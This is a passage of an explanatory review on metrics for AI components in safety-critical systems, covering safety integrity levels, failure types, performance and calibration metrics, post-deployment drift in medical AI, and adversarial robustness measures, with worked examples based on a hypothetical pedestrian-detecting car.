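# Metrics for AI Performance, Robustness, Safety and Sustainability in Safety-Critical Systems

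## Safety-critical systems and what it means to validate a metric

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Common examples are aircraft controls, railway signals, car brakes and the emergency shut-down of a chemical plant. Before artificial intelligence (AI) may take over part of such a system, someone has to show by measurement that the result is safe enough. They do this with metrics, which are rules that turn observations of a system into a number meant to represent one of its properties. Performance metrics measure how often an AI component gives the right answer, and robustness metrics measure how well its answers hold up when the input changes. Safety metrics weight errors by the danger they create. Sustainability metrics cover things such as the energy a component uses or saves.

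Most of the components at issue are built with machine learning. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain that programmers write the rules of conventional software, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from training data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. They reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method in this sense existed for machine-learning software.

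### Hazard, risk and the safety function

In a hypothetical car, a camera behind the windscreen takes ten images a second. A neural network, a machine-learning model built from layers of simple computing units, gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person in the car's path. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a detection. Control software checks the last three images before braking would come too late, and triggers the emergency brake if at least two of them contain a detection. The score of 0.5 is a threshold. Engineers also use "threshold" for the value a metric must reach before they accept a system, such as "at least 99% of pedestrians detected".

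A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The main hazard here is that the car fails to brake for a person in the road. It follows from false negatives, in which the network fails to report someone who is there. This hazard does not always lead to harm, since the driver may brake or the person may jump aside. Braking hard when nobody is there is also a hazard, because the car behind may not stop in time. Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity.

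IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Its overview (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as the risk that society accepts in a given context. Engineers reduce a risk to the tolerable level with safety functions. Each safety function has a task and a required likelihood of carrying it out, called its safety integrity. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and the whole function must reduce the risk of rupture by a factor of 150. The hazard analysis determines the task, and the risk assessment determines the factor. For the car, the task is to brake in time for a person in the road, and safety integrity requires a number for how rarely the brake may fail to do so.

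### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety integrity in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two numerical scales, because some safety functions are rarely needed and others operate all the time. Intertek, a testing company, gives both scales in its guide *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). A function needed in an emergency no more than once a year, such as a home smoke alarm, is in low demand mode, and its measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. A function needed more often is in high demand mode, and one that keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. Both are measured by the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

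| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Risk reduction (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The probability of failure on demand links the rate of emergencies to the rate of hazardous events. In the IEC's explanation, reproduced by the component maker Omron in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the required probability is *h* divided by *d*, where *h* is the hazard rate that the tolerable risk permits and *d* is the demand rate. Suppose that without any safety function a fatal event would happen once in ten years, and that society tolerates one in 800 years.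 The function may fail on (1/800) ÷ (1/10) = 0.0125 of the demands, which is a risk reduction of 80 and falls in SIL 1. In high demand and continuous mode, there is no division, and the hazard rate equals the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lower limit of SIL 4, amounts to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. It compares this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for general AI and finds a gap of several orders of magnitude. The gap is real, but the two figures have different units. At ten images a second, a network that errs on 1% of images makes 360 errors an hour, and most of them endanger nobody, because the road is empty or the network gets the next image right. Accuracy alone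 does not show which errors become dangerous failures, so someone has to work that out separately.

Humans do not come near the strict end of the scale either. *Control systems*, from the British safety regulator HSE, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on about one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best.

### Random and systematic failure

Failure-rate calculations originated with hardware. Engineers cannot predict when a given relay will fail, but they can measure the rate at which a large stock of identical relays fails. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508, accordingly treats random hardware errors as unpredictable events that follow a probability distribution. Systematic errors have a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove them. *White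 Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes both definitions and notes that the standard considers only systematic errors for software.

HSE lists redundancy, fault detection and reliable parts as defences against random failure, and a well-managed life cycle, independence and diverse technology as defences against systematic failure. A second relay in parallel protects against random failure because the two will seldom fail together, but a second copy of a program will repeat the first copy's mistakes. Most failures in practice seem to be systematic. In an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, reported in the IEC overview, 44% had their primary cause in the specification and another 21% in design, implementation, installation or commissioning. The sample is small and covers only process plant and machinery, but it helps explain why the IEC gives systematic failure, rather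 than worn-out parts, as the reason for having SILs.

The SIL tables list target probabilities, but according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), engineers apply them only to random hardware faults. For software, the standard instead prescribes development techniques, with more and stricter ones at higher levels. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives the usual justification that software does not wear out and all its faults are systematic, so methods made for random failure cannot establish its reliability.

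A trained model fits neither description well. In most respects it resembles software. It does not age, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that a neural network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, unless its designers build in random variables. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) classes biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, comparable to ordinary bugs. But a programmer who finds a bug can identify the condition that triggers it and correct the line of code. When a network misses one pedestrian in a hundred, there is no faulty line to correct, and its developers usually cannot describe in advance which pedestrian it will miss. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) notes that even a deterministic model can look non-deterministic because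 its environment is so complex.

Some engineers therefore calculate as if the failures were random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector. It assigns every image the same probability of a miss, combines several images with the binomial formula and enters the result in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the component failures behind it. The paper also acknowledges that the detector is deterministic and fails systematically, so in the worst case it fails on every image in a sequence.

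How much hangs on this can be worked out for the hypothetical car. Let the network miss the person in 1% of the images that contain one. If the misses strike images independently, the brake fails when at least two of the three decisive images are misses, with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The misses might instead depend on the person: one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps someone crouching in a dark coat, might be missed in all three images. The network would still miss 1% of images, but the brake would fail with probability 0.01, about 34 times the earlier probability. On the low-demand scale, the earlier probability is in the SIL 3 band and the new one is in SIL 1. (Cars have their own integrity levels under ISO 26262, so the comparison only illustrates the size of the difference.) In a million such cars, each needing its emergency brake once in ten years, the brakes would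 fail about 30 times a year under the first assumption and 1,000 times a year under the second.

Researchers disagree about how to treat the failures of machine-learning models in safety assessment. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, regard many of these models as statistical models and want part of the SIL's allowance for dangerous random failures set aside for their errors. By contrast, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause the failures. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that existing methods of failure analysis still apply. Faults in training data or network structure may be specific to machine learning, but in their view the resulting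 failure is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software.

The disagreement narrows once the source of the randomness is clear. The network is deterministic, but who steps into the road, in what clothes and what light, is effectively random for the car. A failure probability for the detector therefore depends on both the detector and the population of encounters, and it changes when that population does, say from summer to winter. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests handling such changes the way engineers handle hardware whose failure probability varies with temperature. The analogy is helpful but limited, because temperature is a single measurable quantity and nobody has a comparable scale for the ways in which streets differ. The probability also does not answer the objection about design flaws, since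 an average over all encounters can look good even if the detector never detects one group of people.

### The 2022 argument

Two sentences near the end of *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) claim that AI lacks proven safety metrics. The paper examines how the European Union's planned AI Act would affect industries that follow IEC 61508. Sovrano and Masetti read the 2010 edition of the standard as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, whereas *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) finds in one of the same tables only advice against using AI for fault correction.

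1. In safety-critical applications quantification has a central role.
2. Quantification needs reliable metrics.
3. Researchers have tested several metrics of AI performance and robustness in several contexts, but the metrics made specifically for safety or sustainability are only preliminary.
4. Extensive testing of the safety and sustainability metrics must therefore come before AI becomes suitable for critical use.

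Sovrano and Masetti do not state the need for reliable metrics as a separate premise, but the inference depends on it, and they expect the kinds of AI that get reliable metrics first to be the first in safety functions. (They also write that a higher SIL means a greater risk of failure. The IEC's meaning is the reverse, but the slip does no damage to the argument.)

The central role of quantification is open to question. If the SIL targets apply only to random hardware faults, a developer of conventional software can reach a high SIL without measuring a failure probability. According to Sovrano and Masetti, whether software reliability can be quantified has been disputed for about forty years. They argue that neural networks and statistical models are intrinsically non-deterministic, which removes many of the assumptions that stood in the way of statistical methods. That description is wrong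 for a network with fixed parameters, but their conclusion still holds if the randomness lies in the situations the network encounters. It probably has to hold in some form, because the alternative, relying on a disciplined development process, is weaker for a component whose rules no human wrote.

Sovrano and Masetti give little evidence for their premise that the existing metrics are preliminary. They cite two works as examples: *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-Critical Systems* by Gharib and Bondavalli (2019), and *Understanding the properness of incorporating machine learning algorithms in safety-critical systems* by Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2021). These are conference papers of four and three pages from a group in Florence. Both concern safety, so the premise has no example for sustainability, and two short papers cannot show that nothing better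 existed elsewhere.

Later reviews give the premise some independent support. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) sorted 63 publications by the European Union's seven principles for trustworthy AI, which include technical robustness and safety, and societal and environmental well-being. They found that quantified criteria were most developed for fairness, and described the other six principles as less researched. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (2024) compiled metrics for critical systems and remarked that many data-quality metrics still lack a sound foundation. Neither review was designed to test whether the metrics it catalogues predict accidents.

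Sovrano and Masetti do not say what the testing should establish. A research group could compute a safety metric on a thousand models, which would be extensive testing in one sense, and still not know how the metric relates to harm.

### Checking a model, a system or a metric

Engineers use the word "validation" for three activities, which causes part of the confusion. Machine-learning developers validate a model by running it on data held back from training and comparing its outputs with the known answers. They might find, for example, that the car's network detects the person in 99% of the images that contain one, a proportion called recall.

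Validation, a phase of the safety life cycle in IEC 61508, covers the complete system, including the car's camera, software, brakes and tyres. Safety engineers check whether the car stops for people within its operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which its makers intend it to work.

Validating a metric means checking whether its value justifies how heavily a decision relies on it. This is different from validating a model, which a developer can do thoroughly with a metric that nobody has validated. For example, to validate recall as a metric for the detectors used in cars, engineers need to compare several detectors with different recall and check whether cars with higher-recall detectors less often fail to brake.

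### Evidence for a metric

Repeatability is the most basic evidence for a metric, meaning that the same system, measured again under the same conditions, should give nearly the same number. To measure recall repeatably, two laboratories must agree on who counts as a pedestrian and how closely the network has to locate the person, and the sample must be large enough. If the true miss rate is 1% and the test contains 1,000 independent cases, chance alone will commonly produce anything from 4 to 16 misses, or a measured recall of 98.4% to 99.6%. A difference of half a percentage point between two detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

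The rule must also fit the concept it is meant to measure. Recall counts a missed person far away on the pavement the same as one ten metres ahead in the lane, which is defensible for a performance metric but much less so for a safety metric. A more obvious mismatch occurs when a score depends on the unit of measurement. The catalogue by Awadid and colleagues includes a metric for data correctness, 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between a recorded value and the true one. If a pedestrian's recorded position is half a metre off, the score is 0.67 with *d* in metres and 0.02 with *d* in centimetres, although the quality of the data is the same. The score is therefore meaningless until somebody fixes the scale and justifies it.

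Predictive validity is the degree to which a metric's value predicts an outcome that matters, here hazardous failures in operation. A metric can be repeatable and seem sensible but still lack it. Suppose the hypothetical car could use either of two detectors. Detector A misses 1% of the images that contain a person, but its misses all fall on the same few people. Detector B misses 2%, scattered independently over images. A has the higher recall, at 99% against 98%. But if the car brakes when it detects a person in at least two images out of three, it fails to brake on 1% of the demands with A and on about 0.12% with B. Choosing by recall would therefore select the detector that fails to brake about eight times as often. Evidence of predictive validity has to come from failures of the whole system, counted separately from the data that produced the metric, rather than from a correlation between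 test scores.

Finally, a metric should be hard to improve without really improving the system. Once a certificate or contract depends on a metric, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, lowering the car's score threshold from 0.5 to zero turns every image into a detection and raises recall to 100%, but the car then brakes constantly and its owner switches the system off. Subtler methods include dropping difficult images from the test set or training on images that closely resemble those in it. A past correlation between the metric and safety may not hold once developers aim at the metric, because it arose among systems whose developers were not yet doing so.

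Metrics differ widely in how much of this evidence supports them, and a four-step scale is enough to sort them. The scale is a working convention and isn't part of any standard.

1. Proposed: someone has defined the metric and given reasons for it, perhaps with an invented example.
2. Computed on public data: researchers have calculated it for models and datasets that others can obtain, so that others can repeat the calculation.
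3. Shown to track system-level failures: across several models or versions, the metric has moved with the failure rate of the complete system, for example with missed braking in simulation or on a test track.
4. Confirmed in operation: records from real use bear out the relation.

Doing more second-step work does not move a metric to the third step. The "extensive testing" of 2022 could mean a lot of work at step two, or it could mean steps three and four, and it strongly supports the argument only if it means the latter. A metric's position on the scale also applies only to a particular use. Results from dry motorways in daylight provide little evidence about a city at night, and Awadid and colleagues observe that many AI prototypes have an operational design domain that is vague or simply equated with whatever the training data contained. For such a prototype, nobody can say where a confirmed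 relation is supposed to hold.

The last step resembles the "proven in use" argument in conventional engineering. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* says the conditions for that argument include a documented envelope of use and a history of dangerous failures below the required rate, backed by an effective reporting system. It describes the argument's direct transfer to AI as an open question. Even if the argument did transfer, it would validate a component rather than a metric. If one detector with 99% recall ran for ten years without a failure to brake, its owners would have good reason to trust it, but they would not know whether another detector with 99% recall is as safe, or whether one with 95% recall would have done as well.

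## Metrics of performance

Developers compute recall and several other metrics from four counts: true positives (people correctly reported), false negatives (people missed), false positives or false alarms (reports when nobody is there) and true negatives (empty images without a report). The table of these counts is called the confusion matrix. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical car test its network on 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. With the score threshold at 0.5, the network finds 95 of the pedestrians, misses 5 and raises 99 false alarms.

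| | Person in the image | Nobody in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95 true positives (TP) | 99 false positives (FP) |
| No detection | 5 false negatives (FN) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) |

The next table gives the main metrics for this result, for the same network with the threshold raised to 0.9 (50 people found, 4 false alarms), and for a detector that never reports anyone. The first five definitions follow the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the detector's answers and the truth, with both written as 0 or 1.

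| Metric | Formula | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Never reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 98.96% | 99.46% | 99.00% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 49.0% | 92.6% | undefined |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.0% | 99.96% | 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 0% |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.68 | 0.68 | undefined |

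Accuracy is nearly useless here. A detector that never reports anyone has a higher accuracy than the network, because 99% of the images are empty. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common alternative, but it does not help much in evaluating a brake. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the network misses 50 people instead of 5, yet accuracy and F1 both go up and the Matthews coefficient stays the same. A developer who tuned the threshold for the best F1 would therefore choose 0.9. All three formulas treat misses and false alarms symmetrically, so swapping the two numbers, with the other two counts fixed, would not change the result.

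Precision is easy to confuse with recall. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023), a paper on safety-critical systems, explains a precision near 1 as a sign that the model missed no positives, which describes recall. At the 0.9 threshold, precision is 93% even though the network misses half the people. Precision also depends on how common people are in the images. With the recall and specificity in the first column, precision would be below 1% if one image in 10,000 contained a person and 99% if half of them did.

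The 95% recall is uncertain because it is based on only 100 of the 10,000 images, those that show a person. With 5 misses in 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 88.7% to 98.4%. This interval assumes that the 100 cases are independent. If the images show 20 pedestrians five times each, and all five misses are of one person, the evidence is closer to one miss in 20, which gives an interval from 75.1% to 99.9%. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for biomedical images, lists the neglect of such grouping, for example several images from one patient, as a common flaw.

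### Curves over all thresholds

Developers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to evaluate the scores independently of any one threshold. It plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random image with a person gets a higher score than a random image without one. A network that cannot distinguish the two kinds of image has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUROC of 1. The thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 in the example give two points on the curve. If the curve stays on or above the straight lines joining these points to each other and to the curve's endpoints, the area is at least 0.97.

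Experts disagree about using AUROC when positives are rare. ISO/IEC calls the precision-recall curve more suitable for unbalanced data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds to call AUROC misleading. They argue that it measures only how well the scores separate positives from negatives, and that the precision-recall curve disregards true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. In the example, the network ranks images very well, but half its alarms are false. Neither figure measures how often the driver behind will face a braking car, which depends on how often two false alarms fall within three images.

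AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Dividing the car's scores by 100 would likewise leave AUROC unchanged but disable the brake.

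### Detecting objects

A car's object detector must locate people as well as detect their presence. It draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Developers compare the box with one that a human annotator drew, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes for a person are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but the detector's box is 10 pixels to the side of the annotator's, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection if the minimum IoU is 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.75, the person counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false alarm.

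As Maier-Hein and colleagues point out, object detection has no true negatives, since nobody can count the places where a detector rightly drew no box. This rules out accuracy, specificity and AUROC. The usual summary is average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. The evaluator sorts the detections by score, records the precision each time a new object is found, adds up these precisions and divides by the number of objects present. Suppose there are four people and the detector draws five boxes, which in order of score are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precisions at the three correct boxes are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the person the detector missed contributes zero, so average precision is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69.

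Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of a detector's average precision over all classes. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *WP1 State of the Art*, a report for a French project on approving autonomous vehicles, describe mAP as the standard in detection competitions. They consider such evaluation necessary but insufficient for safety, because nobody can test a vehicle in all traffic conditions. Averaging can also hide poor performance on one class. A detector that scores 0.9 for cars, 0.9 for lorries and 0.6 for pedestrians has an mAP of 0.8, the same as one that scores 0.8 for each. Average precision also summarises performance across many confidence thresholds, whereas a car on the road uses one.

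### The cost of an error

Expected cost treats misses and false alarms differently by assigning a cost to each. It is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its cost, divided by the number of cases. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the network's errors have a total cost of 5*r* + 99 at the 0.5 threshold and 50*r* + 4 at the 0.9 threshold. The lower threshold is better whenever *r* exceeds about 2.1. With *r* = 20, the totals are 199 and 1,004, whereas the F1 scores are almost the same. Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost when some misclassifications are worse than others, and note that few people in biomedical imaging know it.

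The same ratio determines the right threshold. If the score is a true probability, acting is worthwhile once it reaches 1 / (1 + *r*). For ADNEX, a common threshold is 10%, which treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of unnecessary surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply ratios from 19 down to 1.5. The car's threshold of 0.5 would be right only if missing a person were exactly as bad as a false detection. With *r* = 20, it should be about 0.048.

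Like recall, a single cost ratio treats all misses alike, so some detection metrics weight each miss by distance or by its effect on driving. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American research agenda, proposes public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and give the severity of possible harm in each. Developers would then have to keep risk, which is harm multiplied by its probability, below a limit across a range of scenario mixes. The agenda also concludes that generalised performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

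### Calibration

Setting a threshold from costs works only if the scores behave like probabilities. A network is well calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a score of 0.8, about 80% contain a person. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. The evaluator sorts the images into groups by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed proportion in each group, and averages the gaps:

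ECE = Σ (group size / all images) × |observed proportion − average score|

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 images have an average score of 0.05 and 24 of them (3%) contain a person, while the other 200 have an average score of 0.90 and 150 of them (75%) contain one. Then

ECE = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046.

The network is 15 percentage points too confident in the images for which it reports a person, although its average error is under five points.

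A network can have a perfect ECE and still be badly calibrated on some of its inputs. Suppose it gives 1,000 images a score of 0.02, and 20 of them contain a person, as the score implies. Of the 950 images taken by day, 5 contain a person, and of the 50 taken at night, 15 do. The true proportion is therefore about 0.5% by day and 30% at night. With a threshold of 4.8%, the car would ignore all 1,000 images, including the 15 night-time ones that show a person.

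Engineers often recalibrate a trained network with methods such as temperature scaling, which rescales its outputs. The National Academies note that these methods have few parameters and so need little data. They cannot correct the night-time error, because the day and night images have the same score and any adjustment based on the score alone changes both equally. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, from mean to strong. The example has mean calibration, which requires only that the average predicted probability equal the overall frequency of events, but not strong calibration, which requires the model to give the correct probabilities.

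Recall has the same weakness. If 4 of the 100 pedestrians in the test use wheelchairs and the network misses all of them and one other person, recall is still 95%. Reporting results separately for wheelchair users would reveal this, but four cases are too few to give much reassurance. Even if the network had found all four, the exact 95% interval for its miss rate on wheelchair users would extend to 60%. The same applies to any rare situation, and rare situations are often the dangerous ones because the training data also contain few examples of them.

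### Guidance on choosing metrics

Since no single metric covers all this, several groups have written guidance on which to use. A consortium of 73 experts, mostly in biomedical image analysis, developed *Metrics Reloaded* through five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. Users first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", which includes, among other things, whether some errors are worse than others, how common each class is, how small the objects are and how reliable the annotations are. They then follow a decision tree to a set of metrics. Every part of the tree received more than 75% agreement. The consortium generally recommends using several metrics with different weaknesses and reporting confidence intervals for all of them.

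Agreement among experts is the main evidence for the guide. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no quantitative way to show that one set of metrics is better than another, so they relied on consensus, public comment and worked applications. This is a sound way to eliminate metrics with known mathematical defects, but it does not show that doctors who choose an algorithm by the recommended metrics harm fewer patients.

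Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that on average no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. It should also either stay purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. Accuracy is improper for most useful thresholds. In the example, with a threshold of 4.8%, a model that wrongly lowered every probability to zero could gain accuracy by never reporting anyone. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which subtracts the weighted harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives.

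TS 4213 is more about fair comparison than about costs. It requires developers to test competing models on the same data and to keep training samples out of the test set. One of its examples is a classifier that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person occur in both sets, the classifier can recognise the voice instead of the accent, and its measured accuracy will be too high. The specification also covers statistical tests and energy consumption, but none of its section headings mentions calibration. ISO/IEC confirmed the specification in 2025 and marked it for revision. According to ISO/IEC's schedule, the planned replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, reached the registered draft stage in May 2026.

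McCormack and Bendechache report that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems to explain why their performance metrics are appropriate.

### Test scores and results in use

A good metric, correctly computed, can still give a misleading forecast if conditions change after the test. Medicine has some of the most useful evidence on this, because hospitals can compare a model's predictions with later diagnoses. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, compared how well AI detects bleeding inside the skull in benchmark tests and in real-world settings. Average recall was lower in real-world settings by 0.066 for research algorithms and by 0.077 (a relative fall of 8.1%) for commercial ones. The commercial systems therefore missed about 13 bleeds in 100 instead of 5.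 For epidural bleeds, which lie just beneath the skull, recall fell by 0.134, and misses rose from about 5 to 18 in 100. The meta-analysis suggests differences in patients, scanning protocols and image quality as likely causes. Specificity changed less, so a hospital that monitored only false alarms could easily overlook the decline.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine clinical use and compared their validation results with their performance in the first six months of operation and in the period after that. The models and their thresholds did not change during the study. None of the four systems maintained its validation performance. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in discrimination, which AUROC measures. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than outcomes did, because diagnoses take time to reach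 the records. The evidence comes from a single author and a single healthcare organisation, and the systems are not named. If this pattern is general, a certificate based on AUROC alone would omit calibration, which often drifts first.

Developers can measure such a decline before a system affects anyone. In silent deployment, the model receives live data but clinicians do not see its output. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends this as one form of prospective evaluation. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent deployment of a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Over three months in 2025, the system processed 884 notes and performed worse than in the retrospective tests. Its F1 for a yes-or-no judgement was 0.76. Macro F1, which normally gives rare and common categories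 equal weight, was 0.52, and the system's severity grade matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes.

In an older case, a widely used system performed poorly. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently at a large academic centre, its AUROC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

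All these studies compare a model's scores in different settings, or the same metric before and after deployment. They show how stable the scores are, but they do not establish predictive validity, because none relates test scores to harm. Kopanitsa excluded patient outcomes, and the recall figures for brain bleeds do not show how many patients were harmed when the model missed a bleed, since a radiologist may have seen it anyway.

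Even the simpler comparison is rare. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found mostly AUROC values of 0.90 or more at outside hospitals. Recall fell modestly, but specificity and calibration often declined. None of the studies it covered had deployed a model prospectively in live care. Of the 37 studies reviewed in *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, only two reported any real-time or prospective test. One of the two gave a figure, a fall in R² (the share of variation the model explains) from 0.989 to 0.984, but provided few details about the people tested.

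## Metrics of robustness

The models in the hospital studies did worse when patients, scanners or records differed from the test data. Robustness metrics are meant to measure in advance how a network reacts when its input changes. They cover three separate properties: whether the output stays correct under the worst small change, whether it stays correct under ordinary variation such as fog or blur, and whether the system detects an input unlike its training data. A network can have one of these properties without the others. The car's pedestrian detector might withstand any tiny change to its pixel values, but fail in fog and still report an empty road with high confidence.

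### The worst small change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Researchers measure the size of the alteration with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 100 of them change by 0.02 each, the L∞ norm is 0.02 and the L2 norm is 0.2.

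Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and after every change of size ε or less. For a single input, the smallest damaging perturbation is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Robust accuracy at size ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose smallest damaging perturbation is larger than ε.

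For a linear detector, the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has an exact formula. Suppose the detector computes the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 5 from two measurements and reports a person when the score is positive. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the score is 5. Changing the measurements in the direction that lowers the score fastest reduces it by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of L2 distance, so the smallest change that brings the score to zero has size 5/5 = 1. A deep network's slope varies with its input, and finding the exact smallest perturbation is a hard search problem.

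CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) extends the linear calculation to deep networks. It divides the margin between the winning score and the runner-up by the steepest slope of that margin near the input. Since nobody can check the slope everywhere, the evaluator computes it at batches of random nearby points, keeps the largest value from each batch, and fits a distribution from extreme-value theory to these maxima to estimate the true maximum. With a margin of 2 and an estimated maximum slope of 4, the CLEVER score is 0.5. If the samples missed a spot where the slope is 10, the score should be at most 0.2. CLEVER is thus an estimate, and it dangerously overstates robustness when the sampling is poor.

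A certified radius is a perturbation size up to which a mathematical proof rules out any change in the model's answer. It is therefore a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers every perturbation up to 0.3 and an attack changes the answer with a perturbation of 0.9, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

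### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Developers usually measure robust accuracy by attacking the network. A common method, projected gradient descent, changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds ε. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and attacks succeed on 300 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a proof then shows that 450 of the remaining 600 have no adversarial example within ε, the true figure is between 45% and 60%.

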